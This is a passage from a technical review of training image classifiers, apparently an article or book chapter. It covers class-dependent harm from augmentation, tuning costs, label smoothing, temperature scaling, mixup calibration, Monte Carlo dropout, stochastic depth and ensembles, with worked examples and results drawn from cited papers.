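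This explains why an obvious remedy fails. Balestriero and colleagues had tried leaving out random crops for the harmed classes only, but uncropped wheel pictures do not stop the cropped cars from teaching the wrong lesson. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes that the network had begun to predict wrongly more often, such as "car":

| Random cropping | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, 50 harmed classes |
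|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Milder for 50 wrongly predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The last option recovered almost half of the loss while barely lowering the average. Since they seem to have chosen the classes and measured the improvement on the same images, the gain on new images may be smaller.

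Mixing can cause similar problems. Kirichenko and colleagues found that mixup on CIFAR-100 could increase confusion between related classes, and *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) proposes choosing mixing methods partly by how unevenly they affect the classes. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures this unevenness as the gap between the highest and lowest class accuracy, with and without augmentation. The gap is easy to compute but depends on only two classes, so it can miss harm to the others.

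To check for such harm, one can train a second model with milder augmentation and compare, for each class, how many of its images each model misses and how many other images each model wrongly assigns to it. The second count helps find the class whose augmentation needs changing.

Chance alone can produce large drops in class accuracy in this comparison. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. Suppose that two models are equally good, but on 20% of the images one is right and the other wrong. For a single class, the difference in accuracy then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2/50}$, or 6.3 points. Across 1,000 classes, the largest drop from chance alone would be about 20 points. Training with several seeds reduces the part of this noise that comes from training, but confirming a drop in a particular class also requires new test images and a check of its labels.

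### A tuning procedure

1. Train a baseline with crops and flips, and tune its learning rate and weight decay. Use at least three seeds, and record clean error, accuracy per class and a score for each failure that matters.
2. Add one method for each of those failures and test it on that failure. Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotated copies as well as the originals. Its accuracy under the worst of several rotations rose from 15.3% to 49.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 81.1%. A test on clean images alone would have rejected a method that did its job.
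3. Combine the methods that worked, starting each below its best individual strength, and tune them together. One way to limit the search is to raise several strengths at once, as Steiner and colleagues did with their seven levels. The validation set should include altered images that differ from those in the final test.
4. Train the two or three best recipes for longer. A recipe that underfitted in the short run may overtake the others.
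5. Remove each method in turn and repeat all the tests. If a removal makes the training fail, adjust the learning rate or weight decay before judging the method. Leave out any method whose removal makes no measurable difference.

The poor dropout results of Opperman and colleagues show why steps 3 and 5 matter even for small models.

### What the runs cost

Turning each of the four methods on or off gives $2^4 = 16$ recipes, or 48 training runs with three seeds per recipe. The 86-million-parameter DeiT took 53 hours to train on a machine with eight GPUs, so 48 such runs would take 106 days on that machine.

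Suppose the methods are TrivialAugment, CutMix, Random Erasing and stochastic depth. A smaller design trains only the eight recipes with an even number of methods: none, each of the six possible pairs, and all four. With one seed each, the eight runs take about 18 days. Each method is on in four runs and off in the other four, so the difference between the average results of the two groups estimates its effect.

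The precision depends on how much results vary from run to run. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, close to what Siedel and colleagues found for corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Runs | Standard error of one method's effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 recipes, three seeds | 48 | 0.14 points |
| Full recipe and four removals, three seeds | 15 | 0.41 points |
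| Eight recipes, one seed | 8 | 0.35 points |

The eight-run design is slightly more precise than the removals and takes about half the compute, because every run helps to estimate all four effects. But it measures a method's average effect over recipes with and without the others, while a removal measures what the method adds to the full recipe.

The eight runs also cannot separate certain interactions. TrivialAugment and CutMix match (both on or both off) in exactly the runs where Random Erasing and stochastic depth match. If the first pair works badly together, the results look the same as if the second pair did. If one pair does better than expected and the other does worse by the same amount, the two interactions cancel out and neither is detected. Three-way interactions can likewise distort the estimates for single methods.

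If the results suggest an interaction, the next step is to train with TrivialAugment alone and with CutMix alone, and to repeat the runs with both and with neither, until each of these four recipes has three seeds. That takes ten more runs, 18 in total. The estimated interaction would then have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so this design could detect an interaction of two points but would often miss one of half a point.

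## Making a single model's confidence reliable

A training recipe tuned for accuracy can still produce a network whose confidence is too high or too low. Label smoothing and mixup change the network's confidence during training, while temperature scaling corrects it afterwards. The effects of these methods partly overlap, which explains much of the disagreement over whether mixup improves calibration.

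### Label smoothing

Label smoothing mixes the label with an equal share for every class. Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025), in *Label Smoothing++*, give the usual formula, here with $\varepsilon$ for its strength and $K$ for the number of classes:

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Some versions divide $\varepsilon$ among the wrong classes only, which gives 0.90 and about 0.011.

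The table compares the cross-entropy loss with and without smoothing when the network spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes:

| Probability of the correct class | Loss, ordinary label | Loss, smoothed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.546 |
| 0.91 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.621 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.820 |

The smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.91, which puts that class's score about 4.5 above each of the others. The ordinary loss keeps falling as this gap grows.

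Lowering a network's confidence improves calibration only if the network was overconfident. Reducing confidence from 99% to 91% helps a network that is right 80% of the time, but makes one that is right 97% of the time underconfident. In *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019), label smoothing raised the ECE of an 18-layer residual network that was about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10 from 2.3% to 8.9%. In *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), label smoothing lowered the ECE of a very overconfident 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 17.9% to 4.4%.

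Mixup and CutMix already soften the labels, so adding label smoothing can soften them too much. With ten equally common classes and $\alpha = 1$, mixup lowers the average target for the dominant image's class to 0.775. Smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers it further, to 0.9 × 0.775 + 0.01, or about 0.71. This is why label smoothing nearly doubled the ECE of Chun and colleagues' mixup network.

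The overshoot matters most on easy tasks. In *CalibrateMix*, Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2026) used a form of mixup to train networks on only a few labelled images per class, with and without label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, where the networks misclassified about 5% of images, smoothing raised the ECE from 1.7% to 4.8%. On CIFAR-100, where they misclassified about 27%, smoothing lowered it from 13.9% to 6.3%.

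Label smoothing also treats all wrong classes alike, although a car resembles a lorry more than a frog. Label Smoothing++ keeps the correct class's target fixed and learns how to divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network reached 84.0% accuracy with ordinary labels, 84.6% with label smoothing and 85.1% with the learned version. These figures don't measure whether the confidence is better calibrated.

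### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's scores by one positive number $T$ before softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

For scores of 4, 2 and 0, the results are:

| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The largest score stays the largest, so accuracy doesn't change. To find $T$, one tries values on labelled validation images and keeps the value that gives the lowest loss or calibration error.

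Suppose a two-class network is right on 80 of 100 validation images, and the gap between its two scores is 3 on every image. Its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95%. To match its accuracy of 80%, the gap has to be $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, so the best temperature is 3/1.39, or 2.16. If a mixup network is equally accurate but has a gap of only 0.85, its confidence is 70% and its best temperature is 0.61. After scaling, both networks are perfectly calibrated on these images.

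Comparing methods before scaling shows how reliable the network's confidence is if users deploy it as it is. If the comparison is made after scaling, it shows whether the training method improved confidence in ways that adjusting a single number could not. The two comparisons can rank methods differently, as *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) also points out.

### A temperature fitted on clean images

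The right temperature for clean images is usually wrong for corrupted ones. Suppose that corruption lowers the accuracy of both networks in the example to 60% and shrinks their score gaps slightly, to 2.5 and 0.7:

| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Ordinary | Corrupted | 60% | 92% | 76% |
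| mixup | Clean | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| mixup | Corrupted | 60% | 67% | 76% |

Temperature scaling improves the ordinary network's calibration on corrupted images but leaves it 16 points overconfident. It worsens the mixup network's calibration on those images, because raising the network's confidence on clean images also raises it on corrupted ones. No single temperature suits both kinds of image. The ordinary network would need a temperature of 6.2 on the corrupted images, which would reduce its confidence on clean ones to 62%.

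Real networks show a similar mismatch. In *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, an ordinary 18-layer residual network had an ECE of 3.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 17.6% on corrupted ones. A temperature that removes the 3-point gap will probably leave much of the 18-point gap. Ni and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that temperature scaling becomes less reliable when test images differ from training images.

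A temperature-scaled network can also be underconfident on corrupted images. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested one on STL-10 images with added random noise. Its confidence dropped sharply even when the noise was too weak to hide much of the picture, so a system that rejects uncertain answers would have rejected many usable images. The mixup network's confidence fell more gradually, roughly in line with its accuracy. This result comes from one network and one kind of noise, but it is a reason to check the fitted temperature on the corruptions one expects.

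Fitting the temperature on a mixture of clean and corrupted validation images is a reasonable compromise if the mixture resembles the images the system will receive, but it usually leaves the network somewhat underconfident on clean images.

### The dispute over mixup

Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup-trained networks were significantly better calibrated than ordinary ones on several image datasets, including ImageNet. The best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.2 and 0.4. Their results for an 18-layer residual network show how much the choice mattered:

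| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | 96.0% | 10.0% | 79.5% | 9.1% |

With $\alpha = 1$, the usual setting for accuracy on CIFAR, mixup made the network underconfident and its ECE far worse. The improvement at the lower $\alpha$ is small on CIFAR-10, and these comparisons use the best $\alpha$ for each dataset.

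Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved that the benefit depends on the number of parameters $p$ relative to the number of training examples $n$. Their model has two classes, whose examples scatter around the points $\theta$ and $-\theta$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $p$ directions. The classifier estimates $\theta$ by averaging the training examples, with the sign reversed for the second class. Noise makes this estimate too long, and the classifier then exaggerates its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities). A short calculation from their formulas gives the approximate factor:

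$$1 + \frac{p}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

Mixup with $\alpha = 1$ multiplies the estimate, and with it the log-odds, by about 2/3. If $\sigma^2 = \lVert\theta\rVert^2$, the combined factors are as follows, where 1 is perfect calibration:

| Parameters per training example | Ordinary training | mixup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 |

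With few parameters, the ordinary classifier is only slightly overconfident, and mixup makes it clearly underconfident. The ordinary classifier's error is large when there are many parameters, and mixup removes part of it. Zhang and colleagues saw the same tendency in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, where mixup reduced the ECE more as the networks became wider or deeper. In the simple model, however, temperature scaling by the factor in the table corrects either classifier completely, so mixup no longer has an advantage.

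Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, tested this on real networks. They trained residual networks of four sizes on four datasets, with three values of $\alpha$, and averaged three runs of each. Before temperature scaling, mixup had a lower ECE than ordinary training in 29 of the 48 comparisons. After scaling, it had a higher ECE in 39. Here are the results for the 110-layer network, with the ECE before scaling first and the ECE after it second:

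| Dataset | Ordinary training | mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.43% → 0.75% | 2.46% → 1.08% | 13.8% → 1.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.78% → 0.83% | 2.55% → 1.08% | 10.5% → 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9% → 2.64% | 5.95% → 1.37% | 7.50% → 3.02% |
| TinyImageNet | 20.7% → 1.36% | 9.76% → 1.55% | 4.98% → 2.26% |

These findings are compatible. Ordinary networks are often overconfident, so mild mixup makes their raw confidence more reliable, especially in large networks on hard datasets. Stronger mixup can make them underconfident. Temperature scaling removes most of the calibration error in either direction and leaves little for mixup to improve. The harm that Wang and colleagues found after scaling is mostly small, at less than one percentage point in every row of the table, while scaling itself lowered the ordinary network's ECE on TinyImageNet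 by 19 points.

Some harm remains because a single temperature cannot correct both underconfidence on some images and overconfidence on others. Suppose a network has 80% confidence on easy images, where it is right 95% of the time, and 70% confidence on hard ones, where it is right 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature raises confidence on both, which helps on the easy images but makes the network more overconfident on the hard ones.

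Wang and colleagues traced the harm to the softened labels. Variants of mixup that softened only the labels had a much higher ECE after scaling than variants that kept hard labels and mixed only the images. But the hard-label variants lost mixup's advantage in accuracy. Thulasidasan and colleagues had also tried mixing images while keeping hard labels, and found no calibration benefit before scaling. Softened labels thus seem to cause both the better calibration before scaling and the harm after it.

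### Repairs to training

Wang and colleagues' own remedy, mixup inference in training (MIT), lets the network mix images while learning from hard labels. It blends the same two images twice, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the first image. If the network's outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$ blend in the same proportions, the output for the first image alone is

$$\hat{f}_A = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)\,f_1 - (1-\lambda_1)\,f_2}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

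With weights of 0.8 and 0.3 and outputs of 5 and 2.5, the recovered output is (3.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 6. Training then compares this recovered output with the original label. The assumption of proportional blending holds only approximately in a real network. In Ni and colleagues' tests, MIT took almost twice as long as ordinary training.

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a network for the worst case among all data distributions within a small distance of the training data. In practice, *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* approximates this by adding a penalty to the loss on mixed images:

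$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i + \rho\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert\nabla_x \ell_i\rVert^q\right)^{1/q}$$

The penalty is large when small changes to the pixels would change the loss a lot. The parameter $\rho$ sets its weight, and $q$ determines how strongly the steepest examples dominate it. On CIFAR-10-C, NoisyMix alone had an ECE of 20.76%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 7.77%. On CIFAR-100-C, the ECE was 21.88% without the penalty and 12.95% with it. Accuracy on the corrupted images changed by at most 0.25 points.

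The networks trained with NoisyMix alone were mostly underconfident. They were right on about 91% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so overconfidence could account for at most 9 points of an ECE of nearly 21%. Weaker mixing is therefore an obvious alternative, and a separate set of runs with a small fixed penalty tested it:

| NoisyMix training | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
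|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ = 1 | 91.45% | 21.17% | 71.26% | 21.67% |
| $\alpha$ = 1, with penalty | 91.59% | 10.72% | 71.20% | 14.03% |
| $\alpha$ = 0.2 | 91.49% | 4.17% | 69.04% | 4.07% |
| $\alpha$ = 0.2, with penalty | 91.25% | 2.65% | 69.08% | 5.74% |

On CIFAR-10-C, lowering $\alpha$ did not reduce accuracy and improved calibration far more than the penalty did. On CIFAR-100-C, lowering $\alpha$ reduced accuracy by 2 points, so the penalty may be useful there. All these runs used the same random seed, and the comparison does not include temperature scaling, which might have corrected much of the underconfidence.

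After the main training, Ni and colleagues' method, MaC-Cal, freezes all but the last layer, replaces that layer with a small new classifier, and trains the classifier for 40 more passes while setting some of its weights to zero at random. This resembles dropout, but MaC-Cal sets individual weights to zero instead of units, and adjusts the share of weights according to the gap between confidence and accuracy on the training images.

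On CIFAR-100, MaC-Cal lowered a 110-layer residual network's ECE from 17.85% to 1.44%, compared with 5.40% for mixup, and added only about 5% to the training time. When applied after mixup, it lowered the average ECE of several networks on the same dataset from 4.86% to 3.29% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 80.8%.

Random masking accounted for only a small part of the improvement. In Ni and colleagues' ablation on CIFAR-100, masking alone lowered the ECE from 16.0% to 13.1%. Updating only the active weights lowered it to 2.9% but reduced accuracy by about 2 points, most of which the new classifier recovered. The comparison uses one seed and omits temperature scaling, which takes even less compute. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, temperature scaling alone lowered the ECE of an ordinary 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 to 2.6%, although from a lower starting point.

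CalibrateMix is for semi-supervised learning, where only a few images have labels and the network assigns its own labels to the rest. Random mixup can combine two wrong labels and reinforce both. CalibrateMix instead pairs a labelled image with an unlabelled one so that one is easy and the other hard, giving priority to pairs that look different. It measures an image's difficulty by how far the score of its assigned class has exceeded the next highest score during training.

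With 25 labelled images per class on CIFAR-100, Rahman and colleagues compared it with random mixup, starting from a standard method called FixMatch:

| Training | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 29.88% | 21.19% |
| FixMatch, random mixup | 27.17% | 14.78% |
| FixMatch, CalibrateMix | 28.34% | 12.68% |

Random mixup achieved three quarters of the improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) and had the lowest error. It was slightly better calibrated than CalibrateMix on this task with FlexMatch, another semi-supervised method. When all the images had labels, CalibrateMix lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 6.8% to 4.7%.

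### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A system that abstains when unsure needs its wrong answers to have lower confidence than its right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, since a network can have an ECE of zero while giving every image the same confidence. A badly calibrated network can also separate its right and wrong answers perfectly. Suppose a network is right on 800 of 1,000 images, with 99% confidence on its right answers and 95% on its wrong ones. Its ECE is at least 18%, yet abstaining below 97% confidence removes every wrong answer and keeps every right one.

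The AUROC can also measure this ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Another useful measure is the error rate among the answers that remain after the system rejects a fixed share of the least confident ones, such as the bottom 20%.

Label smoothing can harm the ranking because it doesn't lower all scores equally. Let $q$ be the chance that the leading class is correct for a certain kind of image. Compared with ordinary labels, smoothing adds an average downward push on the leading score of

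$$\varepsilon\left(q - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the push is 0.085 when $q$ is 0.95 but only 0.03 when $q$ is 0.4, so smoothing pushes hardest on the answers that are most likely to be right. A perfectly fitted network would still rank its answers correctly, because its confidence would be $0.9q + 0.01$, which rises with $q$. But smoothing moves the scores closer together. In a two-class problem, the difference in log-odds between answers that are 99% and 95% likely to be right shrinks from 1.65 to 0.52, so smaller errors in the network's scores can reverse their order. Mixup's softened labels could have a similar effect.

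Whether softened labels harm the confidence ranking has to be measured for each recipe. The closest experimental evidence concerns unfamiliar images, which should also rank below ordinary ones in confidence. In Chun and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, adding label smoothing raised the OOD detection error of CutMix from 11.0% to about 13.6% and that of ShakeDrop from 19.8% to about 25.6%. It lowered the error for mixup and Cutout. Mixup alone did very badly in that experiment, but in Thulasidasan and colleagues' STL-10 experiment, with $\alpha = 0.4$, it raised the AUROC for unfamiliar photographs from 80.6% to 83.3%. CutMix made uncertainty a better guide to mistakes on familiar classes in five of Landgraf and Ulrich's six segmentation models.

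Better calibration may also leave the ranking of images by confidence almost unchanged. MaC-Cal greatly reduced the ECE on CIFAR-100 but raised the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images only from 78.7% to 79.1%.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose a model has ten classes. On one image, a single rival class scores 1 below the leader and the other eight score 20 below it. On a second image, all nine rivals score 3.5 below the leader. Before scaling, the model is more confident on the second image, at 79% against 73% on the first. At a temperature of 2, its confidence is 39% on the second image and 62% on the first. In Thulasidasan and colleagues' test, scaling lowered an ordinary network's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar photographs from 80.6% to 56.2%. That drop is surprisingly large and comes from one network, so the result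 needs repeating, but it is a good reason to measure the ranking again after fitting a temperature.

Whether an abstaining system also needs calibration depends on how its designers set the confidence threshold. If they want at most 2% errors among the accepted answers, they can sort the validation predictions by confidence and find the lowest threshold that meets the target, which requires only the ranking. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as asking a person, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%. A fixed threshold of 90% achieves this only if the confidence is calibrated. An underconfident network that gives 85% confidence to answers that are right 95% of the time would send them all to a person unnecessarily.

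Either kind of threshold can fail on corrupted images. A test on these images must report both the error among accepted answers and the share of images rejected, because a system can keep its error low by rejecting nearly everything.

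## Estimating uncertainty from several predictions

Temperature scaling and softened labels adjust the confidence of one prediction. Another approach is to make several predictions for the same image and measure how much they differ. The predictions can come from one network with dropout or stochastic depth left on, or from an ensemble of separately trained networks.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout works as follows:

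1. Train the network with dropout.
2. At test time, leave the dropout layers on and switch everything else to its test setting. Batch normalisation, for instance, should use its stored averages.
3. Run the network several times on the same image. Each pass drops a different selection of units.
4. Average the class probabilities to get the prediction, and use their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

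Suppose a network that only knows cats and dogs gives "cat" these probabilities in four passes:

| Image | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The averages are the same, but the passes disagree only on image A. With many classes, people often measure disagreement through the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. The entropy of the average is 0.611 for both images. On image B, each pass also has an entropy of 0.611. On image A, the passes have an average entropy of 0.484, and the remaining 0.127 comes from their disagreement. People usually interpret disagreement as a lack of knowledge that more training data could reduce (epistemic uncertainty), and the rest as ambiguity in the image itself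 (aleatoric uncertainty).

Averaging also lowers confidence. On image A, the four passes assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 to their own predicted classes, an average of 0.8, while the averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.7. The confidence of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average confidence of the passes.

Four passes give only a rough estimate. With a standard deviation of 0.23, the average has a standard error of about 0.12 after four passes and 0.02 after 100.

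### The Bayesian reading and its critics

A Bayesian treatment of a network considers every possible setting of the weights $W$ and asks how probable each is, given the training data $D$. The prediction is an average over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid D)\, dW$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) replaced $p(W \mid D)$ with a simpler distribution $q(W)$, sampled by taking one set of weights and randomly switching units off. They showed that fitting $q(W)$ to $p(W \mid D)$ leads to the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay, after some approximations. Under this interpretation, a network trained with dropout has already learned $q(W)$, and each test-time pass with dropout on draws one sample from it.

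In one test, they slowly rotated a handwritten 1 and ran a small convolutional network 100 times on each of 12 views. The network classified the first five views as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the middle views, the probabilities from different passes covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a system could have sent those images to a person. For a regression task, ten passes were enough to give a reasonable estimate.

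*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) argues that $q$ approximates the true distribution poorly. This approximation gives probability only to a finite set of networks, all made by deleting parts of the same one. In the paper's ten-weight example, none of the 1,024 possible networks matches the function that generated the data. The samples also form separate clusters regardless of the data, because each weight is either present or zero. The drop rate controls the spread of the samples, but users normally choose that rate for accuracy.

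In a model with one input and one weight, the spread of the output at a given drop rate depends only on the input and the weight. The same weight gives the same spread whether it was learned from 100 training examples or a million, although Bayesian uncertainty about the weight would shrink as the data grew. Deep networks can partly compensate during training. In one of Gal and Ghahramani's regression experiments, drop rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost the same uncertainty after training.

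Uncertainty should also grow where training data are missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted small networks to points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle. Two standard Bayesian methods became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The spread of the dropout predictions stayed nearly constant, even where they were badly wrong. Gal and Ghahramani had seen the spread grow away from the data with a much larger network, so the behaviour depends on the set-up. Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before rejecting the method. Neither result shows how well dropout ranks an image classifier's mistakes, which has to be measured on the classifier in question.

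### Leaving stochastic depth on

Monte Carlo stochastic depth uses the same procedure but skips residual blocks instead of units, so the network's depth varies between passes. Müller and colleagues extend the Bayesian argument to it, where $q$ now switches off whole blocks. Their argument is less rigorous than their claim of equivalence would require. The Bayesian objective includes a penalty for the distance between $q$ and a prior distribution over the weights, and they acknowledge that this distance is ill-posed because $q$ is discrete and the prior is continuous. They use weight decay instead and call ordinary training with stochastic depth "a practical proxy" for the Bayesian objective.

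They tested the method on three object detectors using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Detection accuracy is the mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a detector finds objects, names them and places their boxes. The ranking score is the average share of detections that are correct as one rejects more of the uncertain ones. Higher is better for both.

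| Detector | Left on at test time | mAP | ECE | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Dropout | 0.270 | 21.3% | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | DropBlock | 0.258 | 20.0% | 0.653 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | 0.266 | 24.7% | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | Dropout | 0.505 | 6.0% | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | DropBlock | 0.473 | 6.3% | 0.771 |
| YOLOv8x | Stochastic depth | 0.496 | 3.5% | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | Dropout | 0.484 | 8.8% | 0.726 |
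| RT-DETRx | DropBlock | 0.420 | 7.7% | 0.813 |
| RT-DETRx | Stochastic depth | 0.463 | 7.3% | 0.784 |

Dropout had the best mAP on every detector. Stochastic depth had the best ECE on two of them and the worst on Faster R-CNN. But the methods were not all compared under the same settings. For each method and detector, Müller and colleagues picked the settings that gave the best compromise between mAP and ranking, using the same images they report results on. On Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8x, stochastic depth had a higher confidence threshold for keeping a detection, and higher thresholds generally improve the ranking score.

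The fairest comparison is on RT-DETRx, where dropout and stochastic depth used the same layers, drop rate, threshold and number of passes. Compared with dropout, stochastic depth lowered mAP by 0.021, but it also reduced the ECE by 1.5 points and ranked detections better. Averaged over many settings, its ranking was also better on RT-DETRx and YOLOv8x, but slightly worse on Faster R-CNN. The experiment has no baseline that runs each detector once with nothing dropped, so we can't tell how much either method improves on an ordinary prediction.

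COCO-O contains the same kinds of objects in bad weather, paintings, cartoons, sketches, handmade objects and tattoos. Dropout and stochastic depth gave almost identical results on these images. On tattoos, the mAP of RT-DETRx fell from 0.449 to 0.137 with dropout and from 0.437 to 0.135 with stochastic depth, while the entropy of the predictions rose by only a third in both cases. For Faster R-CNN, entropy roughly doubled. Müller and colleagues used a different entropy formula for Faster R-CNN, so the detectors are hard to compare, and they did not report ECE on these images. These results therefore don't show whether confidence fell enough to match the loss of accuracy.

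The computation grows in proportion to the number of passes, though the paper gives no timings. Going from 5 to 20 passes made little difference to the results, so a small number may be enough. Pretrained models also need more fine-tuning to work with randomness left on. After brief fine-tuning, the detectors tolerated drop rates of only about 1%, so Müller and colleagues fine-tuned them for 12 to 20 epochs.

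### When dropout at test time lowers accuracy

In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) tested 19 language models with 4 million to 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned each model to judge whether an answer to a factual question was right and whether a continuation of an everyday scene was the real one. They then ran each model 100 times with dropout on at the common rate of 0.1. Ten models were less accurate than with dropout off. A version of RoBERTa specialised for question answering lost the most accuracy, falling from 73.5% to 49.7%, about the level of guessing.

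The evidence is weak for Caiado and Hahsler's conclusion that Monte Carlo dropout is unsuitable for such specialised models. If dropout changes whether a model is right on 10% of the 200 test items, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Five of the ten losses were smaller than two standard errors (4.4 points), so some could be due to chance. Ten losses among 19 models is also about as many as expected if dropout made no difference, and average accuracy across all 19 fell by only about 1.4 points. The RoBERTa model's collapse is too large to be due to chance, but it is surprising at such an ordinary drop rate and needs to be replicated.

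A bigger problem is that Caiado and Hahsler averaged the accuracies of the 100 passes, whereas Monte Carlo dropout averages the probabilities before the prediction is scored. If image A in the earlier example is a cat, three of the four passes are right, so the score is 75% even though the averaged prediction is correct. The experiment therefore measures how well a model tolerates dropout, not how accurate Monte Carlo dropout is or whether the spread identifies mistakes.

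They also report that a drop rate of 0.6 cut accuracy on the factual task from 79% to 53% but hardly affected the "reasoning" task. Accuracy on that task was already 49%, which is about chance with two possible answers, so it could not fall much further.

### Ensembles of separately trained networks

A deep ensemble trains the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and averages the predictions. The networks reach different solutions and make partly different mistakes, while dropout passes all use parts of one solution. BatchEnsemble stores fewer weights because its members share most of them. Each member multiplies the shared weights by its own pattern, built from two short lists of numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that adds 2,000 numbers per member to a million shared weights.

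Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, used 20 dropout passes and ensembles of four, which cost roughly:

| Method | Networks to train | Networks to store | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 | Slightly more than 1 | 4 |
| Deep ensemble | 4 | 4 | 4 |

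A deep ensemble takes a lot of computation to train but can take less to run than repeated passes with dropout. Passes can run in parallel, though *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that this may not be possible on devices with limited resources. If dropout acts only near the end of the network, the part before it needs to run only once.

A few separate networks can be worth more than many dropout passes. If $M$ predictions each have an error variance of $s^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average has the variance

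$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

If the correlation between predictions were 0.8 for 20 dropout passes and 0.3 for four separate networks (both invented figures), averaging would leave 81% of the variance for the dropout passes and 48% for the networks. In a related result, Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different seeds and found that the uncertainty did grow where data were missing.

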